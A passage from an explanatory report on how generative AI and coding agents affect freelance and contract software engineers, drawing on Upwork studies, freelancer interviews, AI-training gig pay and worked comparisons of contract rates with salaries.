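| Qiao and colleagues | Jobs that web developers accepted | Jobs that construction designers accepted | May 2022 to October 2023 | About 6% higher |

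### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison group probably explains a good part of the disagreement. Qiao and colleagues also compared construction designers with freelancers in 11 other markets, and most of those did better than the designers too. Photographers took on about 24% more jobs relative to designers, although ChatGPT could do little to help with taking photographs. Construction design may therefore have had a bad year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, such as high interest rates. If photographers were the comparison group instead, web developers would appear to have lost about 14% of their jobs. This estimate is rough because each comparison used a different set of designers, but it is much closer to Demirci and colleagues' result.

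A study's start date can also affect its results. US software job postings peaked in February 2022. If freelance work followed the same pattern, a study that starts in July 2021 includes part of the boom in its pre-ChatGPT baseline. For example, if demand was 100 for the first half of that baseline period and 80 ever since, the baseline would average 90, and demand would seem to have fallen 11% after ChatGPT. A study that starts in May 2022 would find no change. A comparison group corrects for this only if it had the same boom.

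The studies also measured different things. Some counted job posts, which include jobs that nobody did, while others counted the jobs that established freelancers got. "Programming" also covers both simple websites and machine learning, and demand for the two moved in opposite directions. Demand for routine web work probably fell in 2023 while demand for building AI products rose. AI seems to have caused some of the fall, but how much is uncertain.

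### When help turns into competition

Qiao and colleagues offer a theory of why AI might first help freelancers and later hurt them. AI lets a freelancer finish each job at lower cost, but it also lets some clients do the job without a freelancer. In their model, each freelancer's amount of work is proportional to:

S(a) − (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of the job's tasks that AI can do, and c is the freelancer's cost of doing the whole job without AI. S(a) stands for the strength of clients' demand, which falls faster and faster as AI improves. Suppose c is 40 and S(a) is 100 − 60a²:

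| Share of tasks AI can do | Demand, S(a) | Freelancer's cost | Freelancer's work, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | – |
| One third | 93.3 | 26.7 | 11% more |
| Two thirds | 73.3 | 13.3 | The same |
| All | 40 | 0 | 33% less |

Freelancers do best when AI can do a third of their tasks, and every further improvement in AI reduces their work. Translators may have passed their turning point when ChatGPT came out, while web developers had not.

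The researchers also examined a second improvement, the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Web developers' jobs hardly changed. Under the theory, a market that lost work after the first release cannot gain work after the second, and none did. However, only three of the 13 markets had lost work after the first release, so there was little chance of finding a counterexample.

The model also leaves out new kinds of demand, such as the boom in chatbots, and new freelancers who enter the market when the work gets easier. It can't predict where the turning point is for any occupation. Coding agents can do far more of a web developer's job than GPT-4 could in 2023, so web developers may have passed their turning point since then.

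### Price matters more, reputation less

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed freelancers for much longer, using 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 among 49,610 freelancers active in 2022. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers in translation, the work most exposed to AI, won about 7% fewer contracts relative to freelancers in work with no exposure. By the last year of the data, the gap had grown to almost 10%.

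The study assumes that losses rise in proportion to AI exposure. At the average level of exposure, the loss would be only about 2%, or 3% in the last year. These estimates could be too low for programmers, because the exposure score covers only what a language model can do by itself, not what a coding agent can do.

AI may also have made clients care less about who does the work. Siddiq and Zhang built a model that predicts how many contracts freelancers win from their self-description, credentials, reputation on Upwork and hourly rate. In the work most exposed to AI, the first three factors together became about 8% less important after ChatGPT came out, while the hourly rate became about 1% more important. Work also shifted from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones.

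The fall in contracts automatically produces part of the 8%, but it doesn't explain why price matters more. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI makes the work of strong and weak freelancers more alike, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a good record. If this is also true of programming, experienced freelancers are losing some of the advantage they had from years of good reviews. The study took most profile details from March 2026, so it leaves out people who had closed their accounts by then and may understate the losses.

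### The OpenAI and Upwork report

The most recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a November 2026 report by Chin, Kala and colleagues. It compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. All six authors work for OpenAI or Upwork. OpenAI sells AI tools and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so both companies would like clients to believe they need AI and freelancers together.

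Chin and colleagues found no simple pattern of AI replacing freelancers, though their results do show a loose one. They compared how prominent 63 kinds of work were on ChatGPT and on Upwork. The results fitted replacement in 43 of them, meaning that work more prominent on ChatGPT lost share on Upwork, while work more prominent on Upwork gained share. The other 20 did the opposite. Chance alone would produce a match in about half of the 63.

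The comparison is especially weak for programming. Its ChatGPT data are about 37,000 conversations from individual consumer accounts, and fewer than one in 200 was about web development. A client who gets a coding agent to build a website probably isn't in the sample. By this measure AI had hardly touched web development, yet web development lost more share on Upwork in the year to early 2026 than any other kind of work:

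| Kind of work | Change in share of Upwork postings, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 points |
| Software testing | +0.58 points |
| Scripts and utilities | −0.35 points |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 points |
| Web development | −1.98 points |

These changes almost cancel out, so clients may be asking for different software rather than less of it. But shares don't measure changes in the total number of postings. Suppose web development drops from 10% of postings to 8%. The number of web development postings stays the same if total postings grow by a quarter, but falls by 36% if they shrink by a fifth.

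Chin and colleagues don't publish totals, but they report that content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. The overall number must therefore have fallen at some point between 2023 and 2025, so a type of work could make up a larger share of postings and still have fewer of them.

AI-related postings are those that ask for AI skills, require AI tools, or involve improving something AI has made. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings of the same kind and month, mostly because the projects were bigger rather than because hourly pay was higher. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Together, these differences amount to about 43% more money per contract, which is close to the gap in fixed-price budgets.

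AI-related postings also combine tasks in new ways. In these postings, 8.4% of task pairs had rarely appeared together before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings. For example, a client might want one person to build a chatbot and connect it to the company's existing app. Nearly all the unusual pairs join two tasks that were each common before, so new AI tasks alone don't explain them. AI-related postings contain only slightly more tasks on average, 3.35 compared with 3.19. Demand for new combinations of tasks could favour programmers with a wide range of skills over those who offer one narrow service. These findings are descriptive and don't establish that AI caused the new combinations.

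Postings also don't show freelancers whether a client hired anyone, paid less than the stated budget, or gave the next job to the same freelancer without advertising it. When postings disappear, the platform doesn't show what happened to the work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that even if the client didn't build a replacement with AI, the task may have disappeared, changed or gone to another supplier.

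### Faster work, lower prices

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work. Sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, including 13 who used it themselves.

A freelancer who did search engine optimisation and social media marketing described clients who offered less and justified it by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients could get a lower price just by making this claim, without doing the work themselves. Another freelancer said there used to be an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now did it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, then design templates and AI, and said that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down".

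Hasan calls the problem an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients use it too, the market price falls. Suppose a small job pays $200 and takes ten hours, or $20 an hour. AI cuts the time to four hours, so the first freelancers to use it earn $50 an hour. Then a competitor with the same tools offers to do the job for $80. Freelancers who use AI and match that price are back to $20 an hour, but need two and a half times as many jobs to fill the same week. Those who match it without AI earn $8 an hour.

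The evidence of falling prices comes from people outside programming. Only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, and none said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. None of the nine who worked in software development described any pressure on prices. One web developer thought that AI had badly hurt graphic design and content writing but that web work was still in high demand. Most of the 30 were students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups.

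Many clients now get stuck partway through building their own software, according to another developer, Faisal Chowdhury. AI takes them 60% to 70% of the way, and they need a fairly senior developer for the rest. This could mean well-paid work for experienced freelancers, although each client would buy less of it. Beginners who used to do the easy 60% would lose that work.

### Does checking AI's work make freelancers less skilled?

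In *From Producing to Validating*, a position paper written for a June 2026 workshop, Rajpal (2026) expects jobs like Chowdhury's to become a trap. Rajpal argues that clients make a first draft with AI, then hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. Freelancers develop their skills mainly through paid jobs, so repairing AI drafts leaves them less time to learn to produce the work themselves. As AI improves, clients also need fewer repairs, so freelancers could lose the checking work after their original skills have weakened.

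Translation is the main precedent for what AI is doing to freelance programming. Translators increasingly edit machine translations, and clients pay less for this than for translating from scratch. Yet correcting a fluent but wrong translation can take more care than writing a new one. Rajpal thinks the same is happening to code, where finding a bug in a plausible-looking function may take more experience than writing the function.

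The argument about skill is plausible, and it fits the experiment in which programmers who used AI learned less about a new library. But Rajpal gives no figures on what clients pay freelancers to repair code. The OpenAI and Upwork report found slightly higher hourly rates for AI-related work, a category that includes both improving AI's output and building AI systems. The system-building jobs could raise the average, so the finding doesn't refute Rajpal.

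Earlier Upwork research, which Chin and colleagues summarise, found that small jobs that mainly involve carrying out a task with AI were becoming more common but less lucrative. Demand was growing for more complex services, including supervising and correcting what AI produces. This suggests that freelance programmers could do well by checking AI's work on sufficiently complex projects.

Learning new skills may not be enough if clients can't see them. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 freelancers, only five of whom worked in software development, and interviewed 20 of the 71. Many learned from AI tools but had no credible way to prove their new skills to clients. They also increasingly chose skills to stay employable in the short term rather than to build a career. Permanent engineers can show new skills to colleagues and may get training from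 their employer, while freelancers have to find their own time and money for training.

### Paid work training AI models

Professionals can also find contract work helping to train AI. Companies such as Mercor recruit people to label material, judge AI's answers or test how well it does a specialist's job. This is an obvious option for laid-off engineers, since it can bring in money while they look for a permanent job.

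Pay varies enormously. Gad Allon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, lists some of the company's advertised rates:

| Contractors wanted | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Doctors and physician assistants, for a research survey | $200 |
| Finance experts | $150 |
| Specialists in Git, the tool engineers use to track changes to code | $90 to $150 |
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | $60 to $80 |
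| Basketball experts, to assess AI's analysis of games | $45 to $70 |

Less specialised work pays far less. In 2025, thousands of people worked on a Mercor project called Musen for $21 an hour. Forbes reported that they helped train AI to identify people and products in short videos. Mercor didn't officially name the client, but workers were told it was Meta. In October, managers said the project would run until at least December.

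Mercor ended its Musen project on 11 November because of "project scope changes", according to Ngo (2025) in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. It soon offered the contractors similar work on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour, which cut their pay by 24%, or $200 for a 40-hour week. In *Short Changed*, Wilkins quotes a contractor on why they continued: "We needed to have the guaranteed income, even if it's demoralizing."

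A Mercor representative said the company makes clear throughout the offer that the work is temporary, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Two months before Musen ended, Mercor's chief executive said the company's average pay was $95 an hour. Both that average and the $16 rate could be accurate if specialists earn several times as much as people who label videos. Musen wasn't the only project to restart on worse terms. A Mercor employee described another that closed and was replaced by a similar one paying $10 an hour less.

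Very little of this evidence is about software engineers. Musen didn't require programming, so its pay cut is a poor guide to what engineers can earn. The Git listing suggests they can get much better rates, but an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work are available or how long a project will last. No reliable figures show how many engineers train AI models for a living, or how many of them turned to it after a layoff.

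## Is contracting safer for an engineer than a permanent job?

A contract engineer with several clients doesn't depend on one employer's decision, but they may all want less work at the same time. Contracting also has to pay a good deal more per hour than a permanent job to leave the engineer equally well off.

Permanent jobs can end quickly too. In *Laid off 60 days in*, an October 2026 blog post, British software engineer Samuel East describes losing a permanent job at the media company Plex about 60 days after starting it. East had lost a job at a different company earlier that year, and had turned down another offer to take the £95,000 post at Plex. Plex cut 24 positions. East suspects employers are testing how few developers they can manage with now that they have AI, but doesn't show that AI caused this cut.

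### Why technical workers left permanent jobs

The most detailed research on this choice comes from the late-1990s boom, but the layoffs that preceded it also matter. Barley and Kunda (2006), in *Itinerant Professionals*, explain that for decades after the Second World War, large American employers offered secure jobs in return for effort and loyalty. From the mid-1980s, firms repeatedly laid off staff in good economies and bad, and for the first time cut large numbers of managers and professionals.

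Kunda, Barley and Evans (2002), in *Why do contractors contract?*, examined how 52 highly skilled technical contractors explained their choice in 1998. Many had more than one reason. In a talk on the same interviews, also titled *Why Do Contractors Contract?*, Barley (1999) reported that the 52 gave 92 accounts of why they had started. The research grew into a book, *Gurus, Hired Guns, and Warm Bodies* (2004), for which Barley and Kunda spent a year in three staffing agencies and collected the life histories of more than 70 contractors.

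Evans, Kunda and Barley (2004), in *Beach Time, Bridge Time, and Billable Hours*, analysed 65 of the interviews. The interviewees included software developers, hardware designers, testers and technical writers, and had worked for 18 years on average. About 54% had gradually become fed up with office politics, incompetent managers and unfair treatment. One programmer said that a contractor could reject a bad instruction with "This is dumb. I'm not going to do it", while an employee had to obey.

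Layoffs probably contributed indirectly to moves into contracting, by weakening the promise of security that had made office politics worth putting up with. They could also push people back toward permanent jobs. One technical writer had lost a permanent job and spent months out of work. Later, as a contractor, he was without work for several months again, just as his wife lost her job. He returned to permanent employment because he feared for his family if it happened again.

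In *Who contracts?*, Bidwell and Briscoe (2009) used career histories to study which IT workers become independent contractors. Highly skilled people were more likely to do so, and men with family responsibilities were less likely. Contracting was most common early in a career and again well into it, and the older group stayed in contracting longer.

### What contractors found in practice

Contracting paid well in the late 1990s. The contractors in Evans and colleagues' study usually earned 1.5 to 3 times as much per hour as permanent staff, after allowing for the cost of benefits. Long gaps between contracts were rare. Of the 65 contractors, 21 had never had an unwanted gap, 13 had been out of work for up to two months, and nine for three to eight months. The other 22 didn't mention any gaps.

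Kunda and colleagues found that many contractors still felt anxious and estranged. Contractors also used their freedom less than they had expected to. Thirteen of the 65 contractors hadn't taken a holiday for years. Of the men who estimated their hours, 26% worked more than 55 hours a week, compared with 7% of men in permanent jobs as computer scientists.

The contractors worked long hours partly because their next contract depended on the last client's opinion. One project manager worked about 70 hours a week for the first two weeks of a contract but billed for only 40, hoping to be the last contractor the client would let go. At $70 an hour, that comes to $40 for each hour worked. Kuruvilla and Avgar (2006), in *Review of the Book Gurus, Hired Guns, and Warm Bodies*, describe this as trading an organisation's constraints for the market's.

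These accounts probably make contracting look better than it was for most people who tried it. The researchers did their interviews during a severe shortage of technical staff and found many of the contractors through a seminar for contractors. They interviewed people who were still contracting, so they mostly missed those who had given up and gone back to permanent jobs.

### The hourly rate that matches a salary

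Suppose a permanent engineer earns $150,000 a year and gets benefits worth another 30%, for a total of $195,000. With six weeks off for holidays and sickness, the engineer works 46 weeks of 40 hours, or 1,840 hours. A contractor who could bill for every one of those hours would need:

195,000 / 1,840 = $106 an hour

If a quarter of the contractor's working hours are unpaid, the contractor can bill for only 1,380 hours and needs to charge $141 an hour. Unpaid hours include gaps between contracts and time spent looking for clients or learning new tools.

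Contractors who work through an agency don't receive everything the client pays. In Evans and colleagues' study, the agency's share averaged about 30% of the total, which gives these rates:

| Share of hours unpaid | Rate the contractor needs | What the client pays through an agency |
|---|---|---|
| None | $106 | $151 |
| 10% | $118 | $168 |
| 25% | $141 | $202 |
| 50% | $212 | $303 |

If a contractor earns m times the matching rate with no idle time, the share of hours that can go unpaid before a permanent job pays better is:

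1 − 1/m

A contractor paid 1.5 times the permanent rate could be idle for a third of the year and still earn as much as a permanent employee. At three times the rate, the contractor could be idle for two thirds of the year. Contractors in the late 1990s could therefore afford long gaps between contracts, though they seldom had them. A smaller premium gives much less protection. If a client pays 30% more for a contractor than for an employee and an agency keeps 30% of the payment, the contractor gets 9% less than the employee costs (1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91), even with no idle time.

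The calculation leaves out several costs. American independent contractors pay both the employer's and the employee's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, although they can deduct business expenses. They may pay more for health insurance than a large employer pays per worker, and some clients require them to insure against damage caused by faulty work. Independent contractors also miss out on company shares and promotions, and they usually can't claim unemployment benefits, although people on an agency's payroll often can.

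Severance pay makes little difference to the comparison. Sixteen weeks' pay, Meta's basic offer in 2022, would be about $46,000 for this engineer. If the chance of a layoff is 3% a year, severance is worth about $1,400 a year on average, or $1 for each of the contractor's 1,380 paid hours.

A contractor's income also varies more than a permanent employee's, even when both earn the same on average. At $141 an hour, the contractor earns $260,000 in a year with no idle time and $130,000 in a year spent idle half the time. Someone with a year's savings can get through the bad years, but the permanent job is safer for someone with a large mortgage and no savings.

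### Several clients, one slump

Suppose each of a contractor's clients has a 20% chance of ending the work in a given year. A contractor with one client then has a 20% chance of losing all their work that year. With four clients who decide independently, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump in which every client stops ordering. In years without a slump, each client still has an 11% chance of leaving for its own reasons, so the total risk per client remains 20%. Extra clients then help much less:

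| Number of clients | Chance of losing all, if their decisions are unrelated | Chance of losing all, with a possible slump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 10% |

Adding clients can't reduce the risk below 10%, because that much of it comes from the market rather than from any one client. It doesn't reduce the average loss either. In both columns, the contractor can expect to lose a fifth of the work each year, though usually in pieces that are easier to replace.

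The dot-com crash reduced both permanent and temporary employment by about 20%, and many firms cut permanent employees first, according to an attendee's notes on a talk, *Gideon Kunda on the social organization of temporary work in Silicon Valley* (2005). The evidence is second-hand and the figures are very round, but they suggest that contractors were neither protected from the crash nor singled out by it.

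Habans, in research for a UCLA labour institute, found that the earnings of people running their own businesses fell sharply in the 2008–09 recession and stayed well below their earlier level after a partial recovery. Self-employed people without a company earned more than private-sector employees before 2008, but have not done so since 2009. The figures cover all occupations, and some of the drop may reflect people who turned to self-employment because they couldn't find a job. Still, a contractor's income can fall in a recession even if every client stays, whereas employers rarely cut the wages of the employees they keep.

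Many contract engineers don't have several clients, since an agency contractor typically works full time for one company. According to Evans and colleagues, companies often limited these contracts to 18 months after a US court made Microsoft pay for benefits it had denied to long-term contractors. Contractors who reached the limit had to leave, even if the client liked them.

Some independent contractors held several contracts at once, in one case six, and staggered the end dates so that they always had some income. But clients can have emergencies at the same time. One developer with several projects was six months late on one and about to miss deadlines on others. Delays like these put future work at risk when contracts depend on references.

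### What AI does to the calculation

AI could reduce demand from all of a contractor's clients at once. If agents let a bank, a retailer and a hospital do small software jobs with their own staff, an engineer who did those jobs for all three would lose work from each. Having clients in different industries wouldn't help much, but offering different kinds of work might, such as building websites for some clients and repairing payment systems for others.

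Contractors already depend on what Evans and colleagues call skill cycles. When a technology is new, the few people who know it can charge high rates. Rates fall as more people learn it, and the skill becomes worthless when the technology disappears. Just before 2000, when companies feared that old programs would misread the new year's date, a tester who knew COBOL put his name online at 1.30 one afternoon and had an offer by four.

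If AI shortens these cycles, contractors have less time to recover the cost of learning. Suppose a contractor spends 200 unpaid hours learning a new tool, time worth $28,200 at $141 an hour, and can then charge $20 an hour more. Over 1,380 paid hours a year, the higher rate brings in an extra $27,600. The contractor recovers the cost if the skill stays scarce for just over a year, but not if agents can do the same work after six months. An employer would normally pay a permanent engineer for at least some of those 200 hours.

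Agents could also make contracting safer by letting one engineer serve more clients, but a contractor who charges by the hour would need more jobs to earn the same income. Almost all the contractors in the 1990s study charged this way. If a job that used to take 100 hours now takes 60, the bill at $141 an hour would fall from $14,100 to $8,460. To fill 1,380 paid hours a year, the contractor would need 23 jobs instead of about 14. If each job takes ten unpaid hours to win, the time spent selling would rise from 138 hours to 230.

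A contractor who charges a fixed $14,100 does better, earning $235 per hour worked. That advantage lasts until competitors with the same agents offer lower prices, as some freelancers on online platforms have already found. In either case, losing one client matters less if the contractor has others.

Contractors as a group gain only if clients order enough extra work. Otherwise, those who use AI agents best will take clients from the others.

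### By choice or by necessity

Some engineers prefer contracting. One of Evans and colleagues' contractors spent six months of every year sailing with his family, and a programmer worked about 30 hours a week to leave time for writing science fiction and dancing. The programmer sometimes regretted it, because working 60 hours a week for five years would have paid for a house. But these people chose contracting when they could easily find the next job.

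Recent accounts come more often from people who would rather have a permanent job. After Microsoft laid him off, for example, Russell Ollie took a contract because he could find nothing else. Almost all the contract workers at technology companies who were interviewed or surveyed for TechEquity Collaborative's *A Broken Career Ladder* hoped that the company would hire them permanently or that its name would help them get a better job. One was told that permanent posts came up occasionally, but "don't hold your breath". TechEquity Collaborative campaigns for such workers, not all of whom are engineers.

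A researcher writing for CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, describes a software designer on a six-month contract. Near the end of the contract, she began contacting people she knew and applying for jobs in case the company didn't renew it. The company did renew it. The account doesn't establish whether she had chosen contract work.

### Beginners and specialists

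Contracting is usually a poor substitute for a first engineering job. A client who pays by the hour expects someone who can already do the work, and Bidwell and Briscoe note that employers give contractors less training. Kunda and colleagues found that experienced contractors relied on networks of other specialists instead of employer training, and that these specialists also helped them find out what to charge. A graduate doesn't yet have such a network or the references that lead to the next contract.

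Even so, young people often end up in temporary work. In July 2023, American workers aged 16 to 24 were four times as likely as older workers to have jobs they didn't expect to last, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Angelo (2026) reports in *With entry-level jobs vanishing, Gen Z grads are ditching corporate America* that 28% of 3,000 surveyed graduates and final-year students in all subjects were exploring freelance work. Those students and graduates weren't necessarily living on it, and 77% of the 2025 graduates had found some kind of job within three months.

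A contract can still be worth taking for a beginner who would otherwise be unemployed, especially if it puts them in a team with experienced engineers. The work matters more than the hourly rate. *Do Peripheral Workers Do Peripheral Work?* (Bidwell, 2009) reports a 2002 survey of project managers in the IT department of a large American financial company. The managers used contractors and employees in much the same way, but were less likely to give contractors critical roles or ones that required knowledge of the business. If that is still common, a beginner on short contracts could miss the experience that AI agents are least able to replace.

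Specialists with a network are in a much better position. *Bringing back the subject* (Hoedemaekers, 2007) reports Barley and Kunda's view that contacts mattered most to a contractor's success, because the best jobs often came through them. In Evans and colleagues' study, the contractors who had flexible schedules or long breaks charged $78 an hour on average, compared with $58 for the others, and had about two more years of contracting experience. If an engineer like this loses a client, they may find another after a few phone calls and a short break.

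Specialists may lose some of this advantage if AI moves their work from writing code to deciding what to build. *Outside insiders* (2019) argues that contracting often lets technical workers profit from their expertise but can hold managers back, because managers have to coordinate people and take part in the organisation's politics. Contracting may hold engineers back in the same way if they spend their days settling disagreements between departments and directing AI agents. This would favour permanent employees, though nobody seems to have tested it on engineers.

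### What nobody has measured since agents arrived

There are no good figures on how contract engineers' yearly earnings have changed since agents spread in 2025. Hourly rates alone could be misleading. If a contractor's rate rises from $141 to $155 but paid hours fall from 1,380 to 1,100 a year, income drops from about $195,000 to $170,500.

A useful study would follow contract and permanent engineers with similar skills, starting before 2025, and record their pay, unpaid hours and time between jobs. It would need to ask contractors how many clients they had and whether they had wanted a permanent job. It would also need to keep following people who left contracting, because a survey of current contractors would miss the engineers for whom contracting had been least safe.
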